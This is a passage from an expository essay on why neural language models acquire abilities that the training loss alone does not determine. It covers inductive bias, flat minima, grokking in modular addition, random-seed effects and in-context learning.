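If a bias of the learner is responsible, different kinds of network should extrapolate differently. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, using five architectures and six artificial languages. The architectures included the transformer, the LSTM (an older recurrent network) and Mamba (a newer design that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention). On strings of a's followed by equally many b's, the transformer balanced 66 per cent of the impossible prompts, the LSTM 38 per cent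 and Mamba 30 per cent. A linear model that always ended the string scored 27.5 per cent, as expected, so Mamba hardly extrapolated. The transformer also had the highest test loss of the three, 0.022 against 0.019, so a better fit to the data cannot explain its lead.

No architecture did best on every language. In another language, legal strings consist of some b's followed by an even number of a's. The LSTM kept the number of a's even on all impossible prompts, Mamba on 96 per cent and the transformer on only 7 per cent. Extrapolation doesn't fully explain the transformer's failure, because it also obeyed the rule on only 16 per cent of *legal* prompts. The transformer lacked an ability that training rewarded, even though its test loss of 0.039 was close to the LSTM's 0.037.

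These figures somewhat overstate the networks' performance. Mészáros and colleagues report each model's highest accuracy during training alongside its lowest test loss, and the two may come from different training steps. They also ran each model only five times, and the transformer's results on the balanced strings varied widely between runs.

Mészáros and colleagues propose that a preference for simple rules explains the extrapolation. Their idealised learner considers every program that could have produced the training data and gives each an initial weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the length of the shortest version of the program. In Ray Solomonoff's classical theory, which they build on, enough data overrides the initial weights. But training data never shows how an impossible prompt continues, so programs that agree on all legal strings keep their relative weights however much data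 the learner sees, and the shorter ones always dominate the prediction. Nobody can compute K, and the evidence that real transformers resemble this learner is indirect. The transformer first learned to put the a's before the b's, and only later to match their numbers, which Mészáros and colleagues take to be the more complex requirement.

### Removing in-context learning

In ordinary language hardly any opening is strictly impossible, since someone may write almost anything. For this case, Reizinger and colleagues prove Proposition 3.1, which concerns in-context learning. It builds on an earlier theory by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, in which each document has a hidden concept, such as the link between people and their nationalities. The concept governs a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. A prompt gives n examples of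 one concept, with a separator after each ("Gandhi was Indian", "Jefferson was American"), and then a new input to complete. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a perfect model of such documents gives the right answer once n is large enough.

The proof of Proposition 3.1 constructs, for any ε > 0 and any sufficiently large n, a model that is within ε of the source in KL divergence but gives the wrong answer.

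1. Copy the source's predictions everywhere, except for the final answer to prompts with n examples.
2. There, take the two most probable answers and set both probabilities to their average, then shift a sliver from the former favourite to its rival. If the two answers had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, they might now have 0.49 and 0.51. The model's preferred answer is wrong, and the expected extra loss on that token is 0.38 nats. Since the favourite loses only about half its probability, the extra loss can never be much above log 2, or 0.69 nats.
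3. Multiply this by the probability that a document takes the form of such a prompt. Each example requires a separator in exactly the right place, which multiplies the probability by at most some constant c below 1. The total divergence is therefore at most about

$$0.69\,c^{\,n}$$

As n grows, this falls below any chosen ε.

With c at one half and 20 examples, the loss rises by at most 0.00000066 nats per document. The constructed model still learns in context from prompts of every other length. But one can make the same change for every length from n upwards, and this only doubles the total increase, because the increase halves with each further example. Shorter prompts are unaffected.

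How much this matters depends on the amount of training text. Over a billion documents, the change at 20 examples could add up to 660 nats, which a learner with unlimited computing power would not ignore. At 40 examples the expected total is below a thousandth of a nat, because a billion documents would almost certainly contain no such prompt. The proposition therefore covers both moderately rare prompts, where training rewards in-context learning by an amount too small to see on a loss curve, and very rare ones, where there is practically no reward. On the very rare prompts, the model's behaviour depends on how it extends what it learned from shorter prompts. Real text may contain far more lists of examples than the theory assumes, and the probability would then fall much more slowly.

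### Equal loss, unequal results after further training

Parameter non-identifiability needs no unusual prompts. Take a model that multiplies its input by a number u and then by a number v. With u = v = 1 it returns the input unchanged, and with u = 10 and v = 0.1 it does the same. Now train both versions on a new task that calls for a different product. A small step of gradient descent changes the product uv in proportion to

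$$u^2+v^2$$

which is 2 for the first version and 100.01 for the second. With the same small steps, the second version at first adapts about 50 times as fast, although nobody could have told the two apart by their outputs.

Liu and colleagues looked for such differences in language models. Most of their models were transformers that fill in a hidden token from the words on both sides, rather than predicting the next one. They generated text from a random grammar, a hidden Markov model, and OPT, a language model released by Meta, because they could calculate each source's true probabilities and therefore the lowest possible loss. They then tested each trained model on a second task, such as identifying a hidden grammatical category in the sentence. Most tests used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal representation while the network stays fixed.

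They found three ways to get different results at nearly the same loss. The simplest was to continue training after the loss had levelled off, which raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the grammar and 4.0 on the hidden Markov model. Using a larger network raised it by 6.9 points on the grammar, 4.5 on the hidden Markov model and 2.0 on the text from OPT. The third was to train a network adversarially, adding an objective designed to worsen performance on the second task without changing the pretraining loss.

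Liu and colleagues also considered a model that works as a look-up table, whose internal representation of a sentence is the list of correct probabilities for the hidden tokens. It has the lowest possible loss by construction, so if good prediction were all that mattered for the second task, it should do at least as well as any trained network.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
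|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table did worst on both grammar tasks. Ordinary training therefore produced a representation that was more useful to a linear probe than the correct probabilities were. Those probabilities may contain the same information, but in a form the probe cannot use.

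This evidence is about what a model is ready to learn, and only indirectly about what it can do when prompted. A user who asked these models to fill in hidden words would notice almost no difference between them. But the models do differ in capability if capability includes what a model can do after a little fine-tuning.

There are also limits to how much models with identical predictions can differ internally. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) examines the last stage of a next-token predictor, which compares a vector for the text so far with a vector for each possible next token. It proves that if two models give the same probabilities for every text, the parts of these vectors that affect the predictions are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. Under suitable conditions, certain linear properties therefore hold in all models that give those probabilities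 or in none. One example is whether a flat boundary separates the vectors for texts the model would call English from the vectors for texts it would not.

The theorem limits parameter non-identifiability but does not eliminate it. The two versions of the multiplying model are also linear transformations of each other, yet they adapt at very different speeds. The theorem does not affect functional non-identifiability, because it assumes that the models agree on all texts, including those that never occur in training.

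### Flat minima

Liu and colleagues explain their results by the shape of the loss around the solution. A minimum is flat if the loss rises only slowly when the weights change a little. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures along each weight. A smaller trace means a flatter minimum. With a squared-error loss, the multiplying model's trace is again proportional to u² + v², so the version with u = v = 1 is as flat as possible, and the other version's trace is 50 times as large.

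Ordinary training can drift towards flatter minima even after the loss has stopped falling. Each step uses only a small batch of text, so its direction contains some random error. In many classification problems that error vanishes once the network fits every example. In language modelling it persists, because even a perfect model is regularly surprised by the next word. Liu and colleagues use the fact that, at a perfect minimum, the variation in these random errors equals the Hessian. The weights are therefore shaken most in the steepest directions, and the net effect is a slow movement along the set of equally good solutions towards smaller curvature. As the learning rate η approaches zero, the path approaches that of

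$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\frac{1}{4}\,\nabla_{\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[\nabla^2 L(\theta)\big]$$

where Γ is the set of minima and the gradient counts only movement within it. The drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, or a million steps at a learning rate of 0.001. The theorem covers plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, a more elaborate method that adjusts the step size for each weight.

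The measurements agree with the prediction. On one grammar task, the ordinary network had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Among networks of different sizes with almost the same loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that size helps because a large network contains all smaller ones as special cases, so its flattest minimum is at least as flat as theirs.

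These are correlations, and flatness doesn't by itself make a network adapt well. In the multiplying model, the steep version adapts faster. The benefit has to come from the kind of solution that tends to be flat, and Liu and colleagues prove that it does in one small case. A one-layer transformer has to fill in a missing bracket in strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It can do this with two neurons that together compute the difference between the two counts, or with many random neurons whose outputs happen to combine into the right answer. The random neurons partly cancel one another, so a small change to any of them disturbs the result, and the minimum is steep. The two-neuron solution is the flattest. After n examples of a new task, which is to find the difference in arbitrary strings of brackets, it solves that task perfectly with probability at least 1 − 2<sup>−n</sup>.

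### Objections from real models

The most common objection is that large language models are not in the saturation regime. Liu and colleagues concede that reaching it on real text at scale is too expensive, and Arora and Goyal's version of the Chinchilla formula gives an excess loss of 0.44 nats for a model with 10 billion parameters. While the loss can still fall that far, a new ability may simply reflect better prediction. Reizinger and colleagues answer that in-context learning already appears in small transformers whose test loss is at best near the minimum, so something other than a perfect fit must be selecting models that have it. Moving away from the minimum also makes the problem worse, because more distinct models lie within a larger distance of the best loss. The objection weakens the claim that better prediction can't explain new abilities, but not the claim that different models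 can have the same loss.

Critics can also object that researchers designed the deviant models to lack the ability. The adversarial transformer never balances its letters because researchers trained it not to, and Proposition 3.1 describes a model that no known training procedure would produce. These cases show that the loss permits models without the ability, though they are not evidence that ordinary training is unpredictable. Reizinger and colleagues want to explain why ordinary training avoids such models. Capabilities also differ in less contrived cases. Models from ordinary runs that differed only in their random starting values balanced from 34 to 63 per cent of the prompts, and Liu and colleagues obtained better models just by training for longer.

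The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved copies of models at various points in training, they compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to nine common tests. The relation followed a smooth curve,

$$L_{\text{test}}\approx K\,(L_{\text{text}}-E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa}+E_{\text{test}}$$

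where the two E's are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given data can reach, and K and κ are constants fitted to the results. They then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the models moved to a new curve. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve a great deal. Exchanging the transformer for Mamba had little effect, and changes to model size or to the settings of the optimiser had almost none. They conclude that two models trained on the same data to similar losses will perform about equally well on such tests.

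The kind of text tested may explain why these results seem to contradict the work on rule extrapolation, where transformers and Mamba differed sharply. (Wieland Brendel co-authored both papers, as well as Reizinger's.) The nine tests consist of questions in ordinary English about everyday situations and school subjects, which resemble much of the training text, while strings that break the grammar of an artificial language resemble none of it. The loss constrains behaviour in proportion to how often similar text occurs in training, so we would expect models to agree on the tests and diverge on the strings.

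Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that common architectures and training methods may have very similar inductive biases. If so, loss predicts ability well partly because those biases hardly vary. Comparing models with similar biases cannot show that the biases are unimportant. Testing whether they matter requires training a model in an unusual way.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, did this with language models of up to 3 billion parameters. Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and each source has its own best setting of the weights. Training minimises the average loss, and Chen and colleagues ask how far apart those separate optima are. In a simplified model where every source has a bowl-shaped loss of steepness a, and the optima for K sources scatter around their mean with variance σ², they prove that the expected loss on a new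 task is

$$L_{\text{new}}=L_{\text{train}}+\frac{a\,\sigma^2}{K}$$

provided the new task comes from the same distribution as the sources. For instance, with a = 1 and K = 10, two solutions might both have an expected training loss of 2.09. If the variance is 0.2 for one and 1.0 for the other, their expected losses on a new task are 2.11 and 2.19.

Their method, also called Nexus, favours solutions where the optima lie close together. Before each update, it takes a series of small trial steps, each on a randomly chosen source, and passes the total movement to a standard optimiser. This rewards directions that help several sources at once. At 3 billion parameters, the model had almost the same pretraining loss as one trained normally, but its loss on text outside the training distribution was 0.012 lower. Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of 15 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics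 problems, 8 per cent on the harder problems of MATH500, and 4 per cent on the HumanEval programming test.

So the choice of optimiser can change useful abilities at nearly equal loss, in models that nobody tried to sabotage. The result is harder to use as evidence of loss-neutral capabilities, because models with "almost the same" pretraining loss can still differ in many rare skills. A difference of one thousandth of a nat could reflect more than a hundred skills as rare as multiplication in the earlier example. The Nexus model may have become better at predicting mathematical text, which training rewards, while the average loss over all sources hardly changed. In that case, the better model has acquired more of what the objective rewards, though both models had the same objective and data. The optimiser's bias would still be needed to explain why.

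## What makes training settle on a solution that generalises?

Many solutions can fit the training data equally well, and the optimiser is only one possible source of the bias that leads training to one of them. Researchers have also proposed the architecture, a general tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions, the number of weight settings that produce each solution, and weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights during training. Small networks that learn arithmetic are useful for comparing these explanations because researchers can observe both the ability and the mechanism that produces it.

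### Simple functions and large volumes

Many weight settings can make a network compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. For example, a single artificial neuron might have two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If each w can be −1, 0 or 1, and b can be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, the neuron has 36 possible settings.

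| Function | Settings that produce it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 12 |
| Twelve others, such as "both inputs are 1" | 1 each |
| "Exactly one input is 1", and its opposite | 0 |

A randomly chosen setting gives a constant function two times in three. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis reported a similar imbalance in networks with seven inputs, where simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. They argued that networks generalise because training usually arrives at one of these common, simple functions.

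The usual formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites work by Micah Goldblum and colleagues, who found that language models tend to generate sequences of low Kolmogorov complexity, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models. According to them, real-world data also tends to have low complexity, which would explain why one architecture can do well on text, images and tables.

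Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, uses the volume of the region of possible weights where the loss is within a small distance ε of the minimum. Near a solution, this volume shrinks roughly like ε<sup>λ</sup>, where λ is the solution's learning coefficient. If the loss is w<sub>1</sub>² + w<sub>2</sub>², the region is a disc, and its area becomes a hundred times smaller when ε becomes a hundred times smaller, so λ is 1. If the loss is w<sub>1</sub>² and the other weight doesn't matter, the region is a strip that becomes only ten times narrower for the same change in ε, so λ is 1/2. A solution that needs fewer precisely set weights has a smaller λ.

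The theory applies to a Bayesian learner, which considers all weight settings at once and weights each by how well it predicts the data. With n training examples and a loss of L per example, such a learner favours the region with the lowest value of

$$nL+\lambda\log n$$

Suppose one solution has a λ of 50 and another has a λ of 20 but a loss that is 0.01 nats higher per example. With 10,000 examples, the second solution's higher loss adds 100 nats but its smaller λ subtracts 276, so the learner favours it. With 100,000 examples, the higher loss adds 1,000 nats and the smaller λ subtracts only 345, so the learner favours the first solution. If the losses are equal, the learner favours the solution with the smaller λ regardless of the amount of data.

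Gradient descent isn't a Bayesian learner, but volume may still affect which solution it finds. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting with low loss, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. He concludes that the optimiser's biases can help but aren't necessary for respectable generalisation. Random search is feasible only for small problems, so it cannot show whether the same is true of language models.

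A solution with a large volume is also simple, in the sense that it fits into a short file, because a weight that can vary without harm needs few digits to record. According to Wilson, trained networks with more parameters can often be compressed into *smaller* files than those with fewer. Adding parameters increases the volume of flat solutions, which makes them easier to find. He calls the full explanation an open question.

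### Learning to add on a circle

In addition modulo 113, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A network can memorise the answers to the training problems or learn a rule that works for all pairs. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that small transformers sometimes memorise the answers first and learn the rule later. They trained a network on half of all the division problems modulo 97, giving it each number as an arbitrary symbol with no indication of its size. The network got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half showed almost no improvement for 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after about a million. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

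Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network places each number at several angles on a circle, then adds by rotating. For a frequency k, the number a has the angle w<sub>k</sub>a, where w<sub>k</sub> = 2πk/113. The network represents the sine and cosine of this angle. If the two numbers have the angles φ and ψ, it finds the cosine of their sum by the school formula

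$$\cos(\varphi+\psi)=\cos\varphi\,\cos\psi-\sin\varphi\,\sin\psi$$

and the sine by the matching one. It then scores every possible answer c by a weighted sum of

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

over its frequencies. Each term is largest when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. With k = 1, for example, the right answer to 100 + 50, which is 37, scores 1, and its neighbours 36 and 38 score 0.998. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours −1.97, because the five waves peak together only at the right answer.

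Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made performance much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When they removed the parts of the last hidden layer that carried the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing.

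They could then track how the rule developed during training. One of their measures, the excluded loss, is the loss on the training pairs after removing the five frequencies, which shows how much the network depends on the rule. Another, the restricted loss, is the loss when only those frequencies are kept, which shows how well the rule works by itself. They found three phases, measured in epochs (passes through the training pairs).

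| Epochs | What the network does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorises the training pairs | Training loss falls, test loss stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Builds the rule alongside the table | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Discards the table | Test loss drops suddenly, and the weights shrink sharply |

The sudden success on new pairs therefore came at the end of a gradual process. The ordinary training and test losses stayed flat for 8,000 epochs while the network built its rule. On new pairs, the memorised answers interfered with this rule until the network discarded them.

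### What tips the balance

The network could already answer every training question, so prediction error alone gave it little reason to change. But training also included weight decay, which in its simplest form adds a penalty for large weights:

$$\text{total}=\text{prediction loss}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that this penalty decides the contest. A network can always lower the prediction loss on questions it gets right by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger weights. They call a mechanism efficient if it reaches a given confidence with small weights. If the rule is more efficient than the table but takes longer to learn, the network memorises first and then moves its weight from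 the table to the rule.

A table needs extra weight for each new entry, while a rule needs none. Suppose, using invented figures, that memorising takes 0.5 units of squared weight per training pair and the rule takes 500 units however many pairs there are. Memorising needs fewer units than the rule below 1,000 pairs and more above. With 3,830 pairs, roughly the number in the experiment by Nanda and colleagues, the table would need 1,915 units.

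Varma and colleagues predicted from this argument that there is a critical dataset size, and that a network could lose an ability through further training on fewer examples. They took networks that had already learned the rule and continued training them on a dataset well below the critical size. The networks went back to memorising and their accuracy on new pairs collapsed, which Varma and colleagues called ungrokking. Near the critical size, one network's test accuracy stopped at 83 per cent, as they would expect if the table and the rule were equally efficient.

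Both solutions answer the training questions correctly, but with weight decay the rule has a lower total loss because its weight penalty is smaller, so training favours it. The rule also lowers the test loss, unlike the capabilities of the letter-balancing transformers, which do not change the loss. Grokking shows how training can settle on one solution even when the alternatives perform almost equally well on the training questions.

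### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay is not necessary for grokking in general, since the most dramatic run by Power and colleagues used none. It still helps a great deal. In their tests on another task, adding weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most other changes they tried. Nanda and colleagues, however, found that their own networks never generalised without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, which means any addition to training that discourages complicated solutions.

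A numerical fault explains much of the discrepancy. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that once a network answers all its training questions correctly, gradient descent mostly scales up its output scores, which makes it more confident and lowers the loss without changing any answer. In the usual 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. The computer therefore rounds the loss to zero once the right answer's score exceeds every other score by about 16, and the training signal from the right answer disappears. Without weight decay to hold the scores down, networks can reach this point before learning the rule.

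Prieto and colleagues replaced the function that turns scores into probabilities with one that grows more slowly. Networks then learned the general rule without regularisation, even though their weights grew substantially. Generalisation therefore does not require small weights, and the efficiency argument applies to training with weight decay but not to every case of grokking. In another experiment, the team removed the part of each update that only scales up the scores, and the networks generalised without the long delay.

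The delay also depends on how the network receives the numbers. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of a separate symbol, memorising became harder, and accuracy on training and new pairs rose together. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already used the size of the weights to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. Grokking doesn't require a neural network, since Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method.

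A network's architecture influences both how easily it finds a rule and which rule it finds. Power and colleagues found that operations like addition, which give the same answer in either order, tended to need fewer examples than similar operations where the order matters. They suggest that a transformer can learn the first kind easily by ignoring the positions of its inputs. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites evidence that networks without attention can learn modular addition by a method that doesn't use the trigonometric formulas. Researchers have begun to build in such preferences deliberately. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), they restrict the network's geometry, or force it to treat the two numbers alike, and expect it to skip memorisation as a result.

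### Same training, different random seeds

A random seed is a number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and often the order of the data. The seed matters even in modular addition, where *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the network's wave-like features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some random starting features have a head start over others. Which frequencies these features end up with makes little difference to the user, because any good set gives the right sums. In other tasks, the seed determines whether the network has the ability at all.

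In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 transformers of each size on additions of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. Single-layer models were perfect at the trained lengths but never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, and their share then grew gradually with size. The two groups remained with a smooth score, so they weren't an artefact of counting only perfect answers.

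Their experiment on grammar is closer to inductive bias. The models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit every training example: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules differ on a sentence such as "The dog that has barked can sleep", where only the main-clause rule gives "Can the dog that has barked sleep?" The training text also included statements that encouraged one rule or the other. When 90 per cent of these statements favoured the main-clause rule, most of the 80 six-layer models scored 100 per cent on the test sentences, but some scored zero. Even when all the statements favoured it, some models learned the other rule.

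Zhao and colleagues also looked for two groups in larger language models. Training those from scratch 80 times was too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random values, and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When a tenth of the mixture was questions, one group of models scored near zero on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The groups therefore differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, a modest skill. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned it with every seed. These 80 models also shared most of their original training, so they are weak evidence of how much separately pretrained models would differ.

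In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied models that did have separate pretraining. They tested Pythia language models, which have published checkpoints from throughout training, on simple skills such as repeating a sequence of numbers. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. All ten seeds learned to repeat the sequence at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds.

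The network usually acquired the skill between one checkpoint and the next, and its attention patterns changed at the same time. A transformer contains many attention heads, each with its own pattern of which earlier tokens to draw on. After the change, for example, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token to copy. Baherwani and colleagues took the patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that succeeded and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the rest of the earlier network could already use the right patterns.

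The test has a weakness, because a pattern that points at the token to copy already contains much of the answer. Each main test also used a single prompt and the heads whose patterns had the largest effect on it. Experiments on artificial tasks support the conclusion more directly. In one, each output depended on 8 of 16 input bits, and a transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged its attention towards the relevant bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. Across these tasks, the right pattern was harder to find when the input was longer, and when the pattern covered about half of the positions rather than one or all of them.

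The random seed has different effects in the two studies. In Pythia, being able to repeat a sequence helps a model predict ordinary text, so training rewards the skill, and the seed affects whether and how soon the model acquires it. In the grammar experiment, the questions in the training text fit both rules, and the seed can determine which one the model learns. Since models with the same architecture and data learned different rules, a preference for simple solutions can at most make one rule more probable here.

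### Does ordinary learning theory already include the bias?

Reizinger and colleagues conclude that surplus capabilities need a separate explanation, and that inductive bias provides it. Wilson objects to treating generalisation in deep networks as a mystery that requires new theory. He is arguing mainly against a 2016 paper by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, which showed that image networks could memorise random labels and yet generalise well when the labels were real. Some older theories, which judge a learner by everything it is able to fit, cannot explain how the same networks can do both.

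Wilson reproduces the effect with a polynomial containing powers of x up to the 150th. Training penalises the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. If the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial becomes a straight line, because that fit has the smallest penalty. If the data are noise, it uses the higher powers and fits the noise too. He calls such a preference a soft inductive bias because it ranks solutions without ruling any out. The single neuron above has both a soft bias towards constant functions and a hard restriction, since no setting makes it output 1 only when exactly one input is active.

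Theories that take such preferences into account are decades old. Suppose a learner's average error on n independent training examples is R̂, with each error between 0 and 1, and the function it has learned has Kolmogorov complexity K bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected error R on new examples from the same source satisfies

$$R\le \hat R+\sqrt{\frac{K\log 2+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

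If a network fits 3,830 training pairs of modular addition with zero error, δ is 0.05 and a program for the rule takes 400 bits, the bound guarantees an error of at most 19 per cent. A table of 3,830 arbitrary answers takes about 26,000 bits, which gives a bound of 1.54. This guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1. The network can represent either solution, but the bound uses only the length of the one it learned.

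The formula gives a guarantee once someone has measured how far the trained network can be compressed, but it doesn't predict which solution the network will learn. An appendix to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes a related bound in similar terms, saying that we should expect a smaller error *if* the learner's bias suits the data. The theory takes that bias as an input, so something else, such as volume, architecture or weight decay, has to explain where it comes from. Wilson agrees that researchers are still at an early stage in understanding how scale and other factors produce this bias.

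The guarantee also applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data. Reizinger and colleagues list theories of this kind among those better suited to deep learning, but their objection concerns inputs that the source never produces. If a transformer balances letters after an opening that the source never produces, the bound doesn't guarantee that behaviour, even if a bias towards short programs causes it. Both sides accept that the objective and the data don't determine the solution. Wilson makes a strong case that familiar theory can describe the bias and its benefits on inputs from the training source, but this doesn't extend to the abilities that concern Reizinger and colleagues most.

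### Can simplicity predict abilities?

Saying that a network learned an ability because training favours simple solutions explains nothing if the only evidence that the solution is simple is that the network learned it. The explanation needs a measure of simplicity chosen before the result is known, and researchers can use the arithmetic experiments to compare several measures.

Human judgement is a poor measure of how hard a task is for a network. Most people find division modulo 97 harder than subtraction, but Power and colleagues realised that the two should be almost the same task for a network that receives numbers as arbitrary symbols. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Renaming the symbols therefore turns multiplication into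 addition and division into subtraction. The networks needed about the same amount of data for division and subtraction, as this reasoning predicts.

Program length is a better explanation, but it also fails. The networks learned the formula x² + xy + y² modulo 97 from a fraction of its table. With x³ + xy² + y, they only memorised the examples within the allowed 100,000 steps, even when given 95 per cent of the table. Yet a program for the second formula is only a few symbols longer than one for the first. Evidently, a rule can be simple to write down and still be hard for a transformer to represent or for gradient descent to find.

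Narrower measures have led to successful predictions. Varma and colleagues used the weight that each solution requires to correctly predict that networks would lose an ability when they trained on less data, an effect nobody had reported before. The results of Baherwani and colleagues suggest that abilities that depend on attention patterns over longer stretches of text should arrive later, which other researchers can test on new tasks. But these measures apply to a particular architecture and kind of training, and even a complete description of the mechanism may not be enough to forecast when it will arrive. Nanda and colleagues could watch the addition rule develop for thousands of epochs, but they could not calculate in advance when the network would begin to answer new questions correctly.

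## Is in-context learning rewarded by the objective or a by-product?

In-context learning is a good test case for the three grades of surplus capability because researchers have reproduced it in networks whose training data they designed. They can calculate what a perfect predictor of that data would do and compare the network with it. Depending on the data, in-context learning lowers the loss, leaves it unchanged or raises it.

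A user might give a model this prompt:

> Albert Einstein was German
> Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
> Marie Curie was

GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". After the last line alone, "a" or "born" would be just as natural, so the first two lines must have changed the prediction. GPT-3's developers made no special effort to produce this behaviour, whereas earlier researchers had obtained it by reshuffling the labels in every training sequence, so that the network could succeed only by using the examples in that sequence.

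### Inferring what a document is about

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that ordinary text already rewards the ability. Their theory, on which Proposition 3.1 builds, gives each document a hidden concept, and a model that works out the concept predicts the rest of the document better. Write c for a concept and y for the next word. A perfect predictor then gives y the probability

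$$p(y\mid \text{prompt})=\sum_{c} p(y\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid \text{prompt})$$

The second factor is the probability of each concept in light of the prompt, which Bayes' rule supplies.

Suppose there are only two kinds of document, both made up of short sentences about famous people. The word after "was" is the person's nationality half of the time in the first kind and 5 per cent of the time in the second, which mostly gives occupations. One document in five is of the first kind. Each sentence that gives a nationality multiplies by ten the odds that the document is of the first kind.

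| Examples before "Marie Curie was" | Probability of the nationality kind | Probability of "Polish" | Loss if "Polish" comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.97 nats |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.99 nats |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.73 nats |

A model that did not use the earlier lines would incur a loss of 1.97 nats on "Polish" every time. On this account, the training objective rewards in-context learning, and a perfect predictor of such documents must be capable of it.

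A prompt is still an odd document, since a real biography of Einstein would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that enough examples will still identify the right concept if each one provides more evidence about it than the jump can offset. If an example counts against a wrong concept by 2 nats and the jump can offset at most 0.5, each example multiplies the odds of the wrong concept by at most about 0.22. After ten examples, those odds fall by a factor of at least about three million.

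The test of the theory used artificial text generated from five concepts. Networks trained on this text learned in context, and did better with more and longer examples. The ability disappeared when the training text had only one concept or when its words followed one another at random. It also failed on prompts from concepts outside the original five.

| Network | Validation loss | Accuracy with 64 examples |
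|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
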